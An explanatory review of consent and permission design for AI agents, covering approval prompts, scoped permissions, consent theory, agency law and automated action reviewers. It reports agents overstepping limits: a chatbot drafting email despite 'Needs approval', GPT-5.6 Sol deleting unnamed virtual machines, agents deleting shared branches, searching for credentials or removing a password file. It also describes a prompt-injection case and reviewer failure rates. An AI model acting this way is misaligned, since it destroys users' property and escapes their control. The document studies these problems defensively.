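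Critics who think approval is the wrong safeguard are mostly right about frequent prompts for routine actions, but their broader claim that people can't protect themselves by deciding goes too far. Browser users heeded most warnings about malicious software, and Claude Code's users often reject plans. People seem able to decide well enough when they are rarely asked or when the question concerns something they were already thinking about.

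The planted commands were also ones any competent programmer could have recognized as dangerous, which made them a fair test for an automated reviewer. But deleting the landlord's letters would not have looked dangerous to a stranger, so an 89 percent catch rate on commands that are dangerous for anyone is weak evidence about whether a reviewer would have stopped the agent from deleting them.

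## Can better permission designs produce better decisions?

People read some messages closely and click through others, so the way an agent asks should matter. Researchers have proposed many ways of asking. Michael and Roesner surveyed 21 systems from 2024 to 2026 that let individual users control what an agent may do. They compared how users state their permissions, how software turns those statements into rules, and how it enforces the rules.

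### What the proposed systems do

Six of the 21 systems let users write permissions in ordinary language. Five offer a fixed menu like the ones on phones, with options such as "always", "once" and "never", and one of these five also accepts ordinary language. A few require users to write structured rules or program code. Five use a model to predict the rules from the task instead of asking the user for them.

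Software can apply menu choices directly as rules, but instructions in ordinary language have to be translated first, usually by a model. If Dana had written "leave anything legal alone", she would have relied on a model to decide which of her letters counted as legal.

Twelve systems enforce their rules through either ordinary code, which gives the same answer every time, or the user's own decisions. Most of the others rely at least partly on a model's judgment. Michael and Roesner found no system that combines low demands on the user, formally stated rules and predictable enforcement. Only six systems clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

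The commercial agents did better at letting users change their minds, but they still tended to make users choose between constant prompts and opaque review. Sometimes users didn't even get that choice. Michael and Roesner set the Claude chatbot's permission for creating email drafts to "Needs approval", and Claude created a draft without asking. When they asked why, it said it had inferred permission from their request. They reproduced this at least three times in June and July 2026 and reported it to Anthropic. An unwanted draft does little harm, but a user who picks "Needs approval" has said she wants to be asked, and she could only make sure Claude didn't act without asking by blocking the tool entirely. Codex, by contrast, had a visible switch for its automated reviewer. The switch was off by default and applied to either every tool in a session or none.

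### A harmless request that completes a forbidden plan

Suppose a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". An attacker has planted instructions in one supplier's note, and the agent follows them, copying the raw invoice rows into `report.csv`. It then asks permission to send `report.csv` to the auditor.

Everything in the request is true, and the user has approved both the tool and the recipient, but sending the file does what she ruled out. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show why reading a prompt carefully may not be enough. Unlike Dana's vague prompt, this one is precise, but the user couldn't find the problem by studying it because the problem lies in what the agent did several steps earlier.

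The proposed remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger. Separate software records what the agent does and which files it makes from which others. The screen repeats the user's original instruction word for word and names the file and recipient. Just above the buttons, it states that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The user has to judge whether that breaks her instruction, and she can open the records behind the statement to check it.

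Hossain and colleagues tested the ledger on 80 volunteers, who each used one of four screens to approve or deny 12 requests. Half of the requests broke the user's restrictions. The first screen was an ordinary prompt with a short description. The second added the technical details of the action, and the third also showed the original instruction and a full log in time order. The fourth was the ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but connected them.

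| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension questions right | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from simply giving people the information. The ledger's advantage over the log is much less certain. After adjusting for differences between tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimated that the ledger lowered unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log, but the 95 percent interval runs from a fall of 19.7 points to a rise of 3.8. The ledger may therefore improve only speed compared with a good log. The researchers did not preregister the analysis and describe it as exploratory.

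People also approved fewer legitimate requests as the screens grew more detailed, so part of the fall in unsafe approvals may reflect general wariness. Wariness can't be the main explanation, because between the ordinary prompt and the ledger, unsafe approvals fell by 31 points and legitimate approvals fell by only 6.

The ordinary prompt may have performed worse here than it would in real use, because it didn't display the user's restriction, which someone supervising her own agent might remember. On the other hand, the volunteers knew that their job was to review requests, and half of the requests were unsafe, so they were probably more alert than someone who meets one bad request in a thousand.

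Even with the ledger, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests. When the violation depended on a chain of several steps, they approved 7 out of 30 with the ledger and 7 with the log. One sentence may be too short to explain a consequence that passes through several files.

### Rules that users write in advance

People might make better decisions about an agent's actions beforehand than when it interrupts them. Yan tested this in the simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which were overreach. One group of participants approved or denied every action. In a second group, an automated reviewer allowed eight actions and referred the other 10 to the participant. A third group set rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of the four kinds of action, such as spending money.

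| | Prompt for every action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach approved, when a prompt appeared | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The group that wrote rules blocked the least overreach. After adjustment, it blocked 20.1 points less than the group that answered every prompt, with a 95 percent interval of 8.1 to 32.1 points. It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with automated review, but that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

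The rules were weak because most of them left the decision for later. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules they wrote, and 16 of the 35 chose it for all four categories. When prompted, they approved two-thirds of the overreach actions. Only 15 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group ran automatically under an "allow" rule.

It was reasonable to be cautious about a blanket "never" on spending, since it would have stopped the agent from booking the airport ride the user wanted. That reason didn't apply to private information, since no task required the agent to read any. Yet only 10 of the 35 people chose "never" for it, and 23 chose "ask". They were writing rules for a day they hadn't seen yet, and "ask" probably looked like the safe choice.

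It is unclear why people who had written rules then approved prompts more often. The most suspicious may have written "never", leaving more willing people to answer the prompts. That could raise the approval rate, but it can't explain why the whole group blocked less overreach, because a "never" rule blocks too. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already made the risky decisions. Yan's data can't confirm this, though participants reported feeling in control under all three designs, including the one that protected them least.

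The experiment has some weaknesses. Nobody's real money or mail was at stake. Yan also recruited extra people for the rules group after the original random assignment, although the gap between that group and the every-prompt group was slightly larger in the original sample, at 25 points. The automated reviewer had flagged all seven overreach actions, and a real one might miss some.

Approving an action that goes beyond the original request isn't necessarily a mistake. The prompts used plain wording such as "Buy a $25 airport lounge pass", and a person who reads that and clicks "Allow" has agreed to buy a lounge pass, even if she hadn't asked for one. On any of the three views of consent, that is about as clear as an approval gets. Yan measured how well each design held the agent to the original request, not how many approvals were valid. There is some evidence that people approved actions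 they might regret. Before the task, participants had said the assistant should never do certain things on its own initiative. When an "ask" rule later turned 56 of those actions into prompts, they approved 24. They may have changed their minds on seeing the details, or they may have clicked "Allow" without considering them.

### Choices between "once" and "always"

Yan suspects that the four categories were too broad and that people might commit to narrower rules. In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) present ConLeash, a system built on much the same idea. A user who tires of approving file searches can usually stop the prompts only by clicking "Always allow", which also permits searches of folders she never had in mind. ConLeash offers intermediate choices. If an agent wants to search a file for pricing data, the user can allow searches of that file alone or of the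 whole sales folder. Searches within that limit then run without a prompt, but a search of her home folder triggers a new one.

A study of 16 people compared ConLeash with ordinary "Allow", "Deny" and "Always allow" buttons. Before it began, 13 said they used "Always allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and only 3 said they read prompts carefully. Each person did three tasks with ConLeash and three with the ordinary buttons. With ConLeash, 46.3 percent of their decisions were lasting permissions with a limit, while with the ordinary buttons, 13.3 percent were lasting permissions with no limit. ConLeash let 41.9 percent of the agent's actions run because they fell within an earlier permission.

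Fifteen of the 16 participants preferred ConLeash, and the other had no preference. They were also more confident that they knew what they had permitted, with a median rating of 5 out of 5 against 3. One of the researchers moderated each session by video call, so politeness may have raised these scores.

The figures show which permissions people chose and how they felt about them. In four of the six tasks, the agent went beyond its instructions, for example by emailing confidential revenue figures to outside contractors. An extra prompt at that moment gives people another chance to refuse, but Yan's participants also had such chances and often approved. A study of 16 people that counts lasting permissions is therefore better evidence that people like scoped choices than that those choices protect them.

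In another part of the study, Li and colleagues had each participant write a restriction in ordinary language for each of three further tasks, such as never sending a particular tax form to anyone else. The software correctly enforced 45 of the 48 restrictions and failed only on vague ones such as "don't touch my photos". Participants had to write something, so this doesn't show that people would volunteer restrictions. It does suggest that people can state a firm limit when they have a particular file and task in mind, unlike Yan's participants, who had to decide on "delete something" in general.

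If Dana's prompt had offered "move newsletters to the trash" as well as "permanently delete any message", she could have picked the first without learning how mail is stored. It is harder to work out how far a permission extends, and whether software can determine this.

### Dialogs that make people look

Better wording doesn't help users who never look at the screen. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tried to get users to pay attention with dialogs that delayed the risky button or made the user do something first. Some dialogs revealed the important words gradually over a few seconds, while others made the user drag the mouse across the words or retype them.

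Researchers tested permission dialogs by paying people to review online games. One game site, which the researchers secretly ran, displayed a fake request to install software from either "Microsoft" or the suspicious "Miicr0s0ft". With an ordinary dialog, 61 percent of people installed the suspicious software and 63 percent installed the genuine one, so the name made almost no difference. When people had to retype the publisher's name, 32 percent installed the suspicious software and 60 percent the genuine one. The extra step therefore stopped about half of the suspicious installations and hardly any of the genuine ones.

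Of the 31 people who retyped the strange name and installed the software anyway, 23 had noticed the name and could pick it out of a list afterwards. In earlier trials, people who noticed and went ahead often explained that they had antivirus software. People can read a fact without seeing why it matters, and a user could likewise retype "permanently delete" while assuming that she had a backup.

The results were more mixed when the dialog asked for permissions. With an ordinary dialog, 41 of 81 people let a game access every file on their computer, compared with 2 of the 28 who had to retype the permission. But retyping also put people off a harmless request to store a website cookie. With the ordinary dialog, 47 of 82 people granted that request, compared with only 7 of 30 who had to retype it. These groups were small, but if a company made every approval this tedious, people might mostly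 learn to give up.

In the experiment most relevant to AI agents, participants repeatedly dismissed the same dialog box, typically about 22 times if it had a delay or an extra step. Then a line of text in the box changed to tell them to click "No" to finish early. Only 14 percent of those with the ordinary box clicked "No" the first time the new text appeared, and bright highlighting barely helped. With the boxes that made people wait or take an extra step, between 44 and 74 percent did.

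That experiment compared designs only among people who had already seen many boxes. *Harder to Ignore?* (Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up, added groups who had seen few. Without any aid, repetition cut to a third the share of people who responded to the change. It also reduced the share with some of the aids, but not with the two that made people interact with the changing text itself. If this holds for agents, requiring that interaction could counter much of the habituation that builds up over a session. But the participants were clicking through meaningless boxes for a few minutes and had a reason to want to stop, and no one knows whether the effect lasts through months of real work.

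### Checking that people understood

Doctors use a method called "teach-back", which goes further than making people look. The doctor explains something, asks the patient to explain it back in her own words, corrects any mistakes and checks again. *Utilizing the “teach-back” method to improve surgical informed consent and shared decision-making* (Seely, Higgs and Nigh, 2022) recommends opening with a remark such as "I want to make sure I explained correctly", so that the patient doesn't feel tested.

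One review suggests that teach-back, in which patients repeat information in their own words, works at least for medical instructions. Heart-failure patients knew more immediately after teach-back, though the effect faded with time. One pooled analysis found 45 percent fewer hospital readmissions within 30 days when staff used teach-back to explain discharge instructions, but the trials were few and prone to selection bias, and two studies of heart patients found no such link. There is much less evidence about consent to surgery, where a few preliminary trials have had positive results.

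Asking people whether they understand is no substitute for checking. In one study that Seely and colleagues describe, most patients leaving hospital had misunderstood at least part of what they had been told, and most of those didn't realise it. *Understanding Informed Consent*, a study from Romania, also reports a gap between how well people thought they understood and how well they did. Doctors also misjudge how often they check. In a 2019 study, trainee doctors believed they used teach-back 60 percent of the time but used it 2.5 percent of the time. After training, they used it 53 percent of the time. A method that busy people have to remember to use tends to lapse, which gives software one advantage.

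A mail program could easily use the same idea. Before permanently deleting messages, it could ask Dana where she would find them tomorrow, and offer "In the trash folder" and "Nowhere" as answers. The correct answer would be better evidence than a click that she understood, and if she chose the wrong one, she could discover her mistake in time to cancel the deletion.

The question would have to be rare, since after a few repetitions she would pick the right answer without thinking. It would also catch only the misunderstandings the designer had anticipated. Many people misunderstand what "delete" means, so a designer could write a question about that, but not about the landlord's letters. A doctor who listens to a patient's own explanation can notice mistakes that nobody anticipated.

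### What attention costs

All of these designs take time. At the median times in Hossain and colleagues' study, 100 decisions take about 27 minutes with the ordinary prompt and 55 minutes with the ledger. That is an extra 28 minutes, or more if a few decisions take very long.

Whether the ledger is worth the extra time depends on what share of requests is unsafe. It takes 16.9 seconds longer per decision than the ordinary prompt and lowers the chance of approving an unsafe request by about 31 percentage points. If a share *p* of requests is unsafe, the extra time per unsafe approval prevented is 16.9 ÷ (0.31 × *p*) seconds. That is less than two minutes in the study, where half of the requests were unsafe. If one request in a hundred is unsafe, it is about an hour and a half, and if one in a thousand is, it is about 15 hours, which few people would or should accept.

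The same numbers look much better if software first decides which actions should trigger a prompt. The recording software behind the ledger can flag actions that seem to break the user's instructions. In a separate test by Hossain and colleagues, it raised an alert or reported missing evidence for 113 of 120 violations and only 7 of 120 harmless actions. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, 10 of them unsafe, and people approve and refuse requests at the same rates as in the study.

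| | Prompts | User's time | Unsafe actions that go through | Legitimate actions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt every time | 1,000 | 4.5 hours | 5 or 6 | about 80 |
| Ledger every time | 1,000 | 9.2 hours | 2 or 3 | about 140 |
| Ledger only for flagged actions | about 67 | 37 minutes | about 3 | about 8 |

Using the ledger only for flagged actions stops nearly as much harm as using it for every action, and takes about a fifteenth of the time. The true advantage of selective use is probably larger, because people would read the thousandth prompt less carefully than the twelfth. But the flagging rates come from scripted tests in which the software had a complete record of the agent's actions. When the record had gaps, the software detected only 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps.

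### Asking rarely and asking well

Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough by itself. Yan's automated reviewer reduced them from 18 to 10, and 7 of those 10 were about overreach, yet people approved slightly more overreach than when they had to answer every prompt. They had more time for each prompt, roughly 12 seconds instead of 8, but they lacked a clear reason to say no because the prompts described each action accurately without pointing out that nobody had asked for it.

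In the invoice study, by contrast, people refused much more often when the screen showed the original instruction next to the agent's next action. Claude Code's users also reject far more plans than permission prompts, perhaps partly because a plan is easy to compare with what they asked for.

Good screens are practical when they are rare. A user can make 49 decisions with the ledger in the time she spends on 100 ordinary prompts, so a company that halved its prompts could explain the rest properly in about the same total time. Delays, retyping and comprehension questions are slower still, and make sense only for the few actions that are both serious and irreversible. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, and an option to undo the action afterwards. Yan also suggests showing people which actions an "ask" rule would send back to them, so that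 they don't mistake the rule for a decision.

Millum and Bromwich argued that researchers put consent at risk by sticking with methods they know don't inform people when better ones are available. A software company had a reasonable answer to that argument when the only alternative to a bare prompt was a longer one that nobody would read. Now that there are other alternatives, that answer is weaker for serious actions, although the evidence for any particular design still comes from small studies with little at stake.

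The invoice user had stated a restriction that the software could check the agent's work against. Dana never told the agent to keep anything, so nothing in her instructions would have caused it to flag the landlord's letters. But a prompt can describe a consequence even when the user's instructions don't indicate why it matters. If the agent had stopped to report that it was about to permanently delete 4,000 messages, including several hundred from people Dana had written back to, she herself could have supplied the reason to refuse.

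## What an approval covers, and whether software can tell

A photographer named Pat lets a business manager, Anne, endorse and deposit cheques from magazine publishers. One cheque has a line printed on the back saying that endorsing it releases all claims against the publisher. If Anne signs, her signature both deposits the money and gives up Pat's claims, but Pat has agreed only to the deposit. Open Casebook's *Agency*, a chapter for law students, takes this example from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, which summarizes American law on people who act for others.

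Dana's approval raises the same problem. Her agent deleted mail, which the prompt listed as a possibility, and this destroyed her evidence against the landlord. Even if her click was valid consent to something, it may not have been consent to destroying that evidence. All consent has limits of this kind. *The Scope of Consent*, a reference entry, points out that a woman who lets a guest into her home has not agreed to let in anyone else or to be kissed.

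### What the user meant and what the evidence supports

Tom Dougherty's *The Scope of Consent* is about how to find the limits of what consent covers. Woodard illustrates the problem in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* with an imaginary summer home. If the owner tells a friend he can stay there while she is away, may he bring his partner or his dog?

One answer is that he may do whatever the owner intended to permit. This fits the view that consent is a state of mind, so a person can consent without telling anyone. Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend that view against Dougherty in *Consent Does Not Require Communication*. Dougherty rejects the answer based on intention, but his chapter *The Permissive Intention Principle* first sets out the case for it, which is that controlling whether one consents has little value unless one also controls what one consents to.

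Dougherty objects that people can consent to things they did not intend to permit. Suppose someone tells her friend, "Please, bring your dog!", believing he has a golden retriever when he actually has a Labrador. Intuitively, he has permission to bring the Labrador, even if she privately meant to exclude Labradors. Woodard notes that defenders of the intention view could reply that the friend has no permission but would be blameless for bringing the Labrador, because he had every reason to think he was allowed to.

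Dougherty's own account relies on evidence. As Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, reports it, an act falls within the scope of someone's consent if three conditions hold:

1. She has given consent and not withdrawn it.
2. The evidence available to the other person sufficiently supports the interpretation that she meant her consent to cover this act.
3. The evidence he would have after making any checks he had a duty to make also supports it.

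The evidence can include the words, the setting, social conventions and what the two people know about each other. It counts only if both of them would reasonably have to accept it as relevant, and how strong it must be depends partly on how serious a misunderstanding would be. The friend with the dog can look at how people usually treat such invitations, but he can also ask.

Ichikawa thinks this account confuses acting without consent with failing to check for it. In one of Dougherty's cases, a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English, and the doctor ought to make sure what the patient means. On Dougherty's account, the patient hasn't yet consented to a biopsy if the evidence of that meaning is too weak. If the doctor then learns enough about how the patient speaks to be sure of the meaning, the consent comes to cover the biopsy, even though the patient has done nothing more.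 Ichikawa finds this strange. On the alternative view, a patient who meant to agree to the biopsy did agree, and a doctor who went ahead without checking would be careless but would not commit assault.

The same disagreement arises if an agent guesses correctly. Suppose Dana really had wanted all 4,000 messages gone for good, and the agent deleted them based on a vague request. Dougherty's account implies that it probably acted without her permission, while Ichikawa would say only that it took a reckless risk with her mail. Dana might not care about the difference, but a company checking whether its agents stay within what users allow would have to decide how to count such cases.

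In Dana's actual case, both accounts imply that she did not permit the agent to delete the landlord's letters. An intention can cover things she had not pictured, so if she meant to let the agent remove whatever she no longer needed, she permitted it to remove newsletters she had forgotten about. But she still needed the letters. The evidence is more mixed, because the prompt used the word "delete" and she had asked the agent only to "tidy". However, a mistake would be irreversible, and the agent could have prevented it by asking one question. The agent also had permission to read the letters, and Dougherty counts available evidence even if the other person hasn't noticed it. Because the letters were about an ongoing dispute, the agent had reason to doubt that she wanted them destroyed.

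The accounts would disagree if Dana had clicked "Allow" on a prompt to "permanently delete every message older than a year" while thinking only of newsletters. The prompt's wording would be good evidence that she was permitting the loss of the letters, whatever she privately intended.

Woodard's main practical complaint is that Dougherty's test is hard to use. Someone who applies it has to weigh conventions, personal history, the stakes and the effort of checking, and the two sides of a dispute are likely to weigh them differently. This is a bigger problem for software that has to decide in a few seconds than for a person borrowing a summer home.

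### The test in agency law

Courts have long had to decide what one person's instructions allow another to do. The Restatement calls the person who gives the instructions the principal. Under its rule, the person acting for her has authority to do what her words or conduct indicate, along with acts "necessary or incidental to achieving the principal's objectives", as he reasonably understands them. In Open Casebook's example, someone hired to drive a package across the country may buy petrol at the principal's expense, but not a gaming system.

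The person acting must also believe that the principal wants the act done. Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* quotes the rule that this belief must be reasonable and based on something the principal said or did. For example, if Anne thinks Pat allows her only to endorse and deposit cheques, she has no authority to release Pat's claims, even if a single signature would both endorse a cheque and release the claims.

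Legal scholars have begun to apply these rules to software. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) compares authority to a software specification, but notes that the law doesn't expect it to be complete. Implied authority fills the gaps. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) gives the example of someone told to send something urgently, but not how, who probably has implied authority to choose an expensive courier. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) predicts that AI agents will need similar discretion, because users' instructions will always be incomplete.

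Like Dougherty's account, the legal test depends on what someone could reasonably conclude, but it gives more weight to the purpose of the task. Dana's case is therefore fairly easy, because tidying a mailbox required neither permanent deletion nor cancelling a contractor's job. The Restatement adds that if the person acting knows what the principal means by a word, that meaning counts. A company that knew from its own research that most users take "delete" to mean "move to the trash" would arguably have to read Dana's approval that way.

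The law was written for people, and it isn't clear what it would mean for a program to believe that its user wants something. But a court or a company could ask what a reasonable person in the program's position would have understood. The legal concept of authority is also mainly used to decide when one person's acts bind another, so it can help show what Dana permitted but can't prove it.

### Agents that read requests too broadly

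Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes cases of overreach adapted from the company's internal log. In one, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are separate lines of work on a software project, and programmers often keep some on their own machines and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server, selected some by a pattern in their names, and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the ones on their own machine.

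Another user said "cancel my job", meaning a program running on a shared cluster of computers. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, without knowing whether it was the right job or even belonged to that user. The user had been clear about the action but hadn't said which job to cancel. In another case, the agent ran into a login error and started searching the computer for other credentials. The search might have helped with the task, but the credentials could have been meant for something else, and an act isn't incidental to a task just because it helps.

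OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026), a safety report on a new family of three models, described a case in which the user's instructions were clear. The user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable of the models, to delete three virtual machines (simulated computers) and named each one. Sol didn't find those names where it looked. Without asking, it chose three other machines, killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one machine may have been lost, and it stopped after the user objected. Nothing the user said or meant covered those machines, and a human assistant who made the same substitution could hardly claim to have misunderstood.

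OpenAI attributes such behaviour partly to eagerness to finish the task and partly to an assumption that actions are allowed unless they are "explicitly and unambiguously prohibited". But other people's property is off limits until they consent. When OpenAI simulated its own staff's coding work, Sol rarely did things that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, but it did them more often than its predecessor did. After the release, one user who complained acknowledged running the model in a mode that gave it full access to his computer, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*.

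Coding agents seem to make more mistakes when a request is vague about its target than when it is vague about the action. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, wrote 32 versions of each of 69 requests, such as one to delete stale branches. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action, how precisely they identified the target, and how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran without permission prompts. When the request named its target exactly, 67.9 percent of the runs in which an agent acted did what the user wanted and nothing more. When the target was vaguest, 8.6 percent did. Making the action less clear lowered the figure from 50.9 to 29.4 percent.

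Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would be irreversible and spread to other people's work (64 percent of runs) as when little was at stake (65.5 percent). On Dougherty's account, they needed better evidence before acting in the riskier runs. Two of the three models were small, so stronger models may do better, but what Sol did to the virtual machines suggests that the problem is not confined to small models.

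How often an agent asks also depends on the program around the model. The same small OpenAI model asked the user a question in 31.8 percent of runs inside Codex, but in 10.5 percent inside OpenCode, a program that works with many companies' models. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier.

Spelling out the limits of a task does a lot to keep an agent within them. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code the same tasks with and without a passage stating what the user consented to. Claude Code went beyond the task in 17.1 percent of runs without the passage and in none with it. In one task, which closely resembles Dana's, the user asks the agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are obvious rubbish. Another has an outdated-looking name but contains the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agents tested deleted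 it. They could have found out what it was by opening it, just as Dana's agent could have read the letters.

But few users will write such a passage, because they would have to think of everything an agent might wrongly touch. So companies have a second model interpret users' requests.

### How auto mode reads authorization

In Claude Code's auto mode, routine actions such as reading a file go ahead without review. An automated reviewer checks actions that could do real harm before they run. The reviewer receives only what the user typed and the actions the agent has taken or now proposes. Anthropic leaves out the agent's comments so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer that the user "implicitly approved" something. It also leaves out what the agent has read in files and on web pages, because an attacker may have planted instructions there.

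The reviewer's instructions set out an order of checks:

1. It compares what the action would really do with more than twenty block rules. These cover, for example, irreversible losses, sending private data elsewhere, weakening security, and changing things that other people share.
2. It looks for an exception, such as installing software that the project already lists as a requirement.
3. It considers whether the user authorized the action, which takes more than the action being related to the user's goal.

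The last check treats whatever the agent chose by itself as "unauthorized until the user says otherwise". "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't authorize deleting a batch of them, and "can we fix this?" is a question, not an instruction. OpenAI found the opposite assumption in Sol. The check is also stricter than agency law, which would let the driver buy petrol without being told to. The difference is probably small in practice, because an agent's incidental steps seldom match a block rule.

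The reviewer works in up to two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, and is instructed to block if in doubt. Most actions pass and run immediately. If the first answer is to block, the reviewer considers the same record again and reasons step by step before it decides. If it still blocks the action, the agent is told why and instructed to find a safer way instead of working around the refusal. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person has to step in.

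Anthropic also tested the reviewer with other amounts of information. When it received only the agent's actions, it missed the fewest overreaches but blocked things that users had plainly asked for. When it also received the agent's comments and everything the agent had read, it did worse at catching overreach. So the reviewer needs the user's own words to judge what they cover, but the agent's account of them seems to do more harm than good. The shortened record can also leave out details the reviewer needs. If the agent cancels "job abc123" and the user never mentioned that name, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

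An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, which makes authorization harder to trace. The second agent receives its instructions where a user's message would normally be, so anything the first agent asks for would look like the user's request. Anthropic's reviewer therefore checks the task when the first agent hands it over, while it is still clear who chose it. When the second agent finishes, the reviewer goes through everything that agent did and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

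If a reviewer like this had supervised Dana's agent, it would have received her request to tidy up and the agent's command to delete 4,000 messages permanently. Under the rule about branches, it should have blocked the command. But it would have had no information about the letters, because it doesn't receive what the agent has read. If Dana had asked the agent to permanently delete everything more than a year old, her request would have covered the letters, and nothing the reviewer received would have shown that they mattered.

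### How Auto-review weighs risk against authorization

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer for Codex. It checks an action only when the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox, for example to reach a new website or change a file elsewhere on the computer. Its record is fuller than the one in auto mode and includes the user's messages, the updates the agent has shown the user, and the agent's actions and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also look up missing facts, as long as it changes nothing, though it rarely does. Dougherty's third condition is about what a careful person would find out by checking, and this reviewer can do at least some checking.

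Auto-review also treats authorization as a matter of degree. *Guardian Output Schema and Enterprise Compliance Audit Trails in Codex CLI* (2026), a post on a developer's blog, says the reviewer can record the user's authorization for an action as unknown, low, medium or high, and the risk as low, medium, high or critical. *Codex CLI Auto-Review Internals* (2026), from the same blog, says that actions of low or medium risk can go ahead if the policy allows them, high-risk actions need enough authorization from the user, and critical ones never go ahead. OpenAI gives the same reason for approving high-risk actions in its account of how its staff use Codex.

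Under such a rule, deleting the three virtual machines that Sol's user had named would presumably count as risky but well authorized, and deleting the three substitutes as equally risky but barely authorized. The rule is close to Dougherty's idea that the evidence must be stronger when a misunderstanding would do more harm.

The ban on critical actions applies regardless of what the user meant. Anthropic now has a similar ban in auto mode, where the reviewer is designed never to approve sending a user's code or passwords to an outside destination. A user who wants that done has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Whether a company should refuse something its user has clearly authorized is a separate question from what the authorization covers.

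If Auto-review refuses an action, the user can approve one more attempt at that exact action. The reviewer then checks the action again, with the approval in its record, and can still refuse if the policy doesn't let users overrule that kind of refusal. Unlike "Always allow", this approval needs almost no interpretation, because the user sees the exact action she is approving.

### How often the reviewers are wrong

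In March 2026, Anthropic reported testing its reviewer on two sets of actions from its employees' sessions. The reviewer blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 and missed about nine of 52 real overreaches (17 percent). With so few overreaches, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set excludes overreaches that nobody noticed, which may be harder to catch.

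The quick first stage on its own flagged 8.5 percent of harmless actions and missed 6.6 percent of overreaches. If an agent took 10,000 actions and 10 of them were overreaches, this stage would flag about 849 harmless actions and miss fewer than one overreach on average.

| | Overreaches caught, of 10 | Overreaches missed | Harmless actions blocked, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | about 9 | about 1 | about 850 |
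| Both stages | about 8 | about 2 | about 40 |

The second stage lets roughly one more overreach through but prevents about 800 needless blocks. About five in six of the remaining blocks are still mistakes. That would be intolerable if every block interrupted the user, but the agent usually just tries another way.

The reviewer's misses are mostly failures to judge scope. In most of those that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly took something the user had actually said as permission for it. One user said "Clean up the PR" (a proposed set of changes to a project's code), and the reviewer treated this as permission for a force-push, a command that can overwrite the project's history. In other cases, it treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission. Anthropic has tried to fix this by rewording the reviewer's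 instructions, but the drawbacks of every fix it found outweighed the benefits.

Dana's click could easily mislead a reviewer in this way. She had approved a request to "read, send and delete mail". A reviewer that found that approval in its record might treat it as permission for the mass deletion, which "tidy up" alone would not have authorized.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Auto-review caught 90.3 percent of overreaches. That looks better than Anthropic's result, but the two rates don't show which reviewer is better, because OpenAI's cases were invented and Anthropic's 52 had really happened. The paper also gives a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions at OpenAI, of which 9,280 took place inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the agent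 found a safer way in 4 cases and asked the user in 3. The reviewer therefore seldom interrupted anyone, but the snapshot doesn't show how many of the 713 actions it should have refused.

The worst results come from an independent test of auto mode. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) used requests that were typically like "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", on a system where jobs with similar names belonged to other people or other tickets. Of the 160 actions it judged, the reviewer allowed 70.3 percent of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9 percent of the safe ones. Ji and colleagues stress that these figures are not comparable with Anthropic's 17 percent, because the test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets side by side, which seldom happens in ordinary work. But the test exaggerates a difficulty that does occur, since "cancel my job" was a real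 case at Anthropic.

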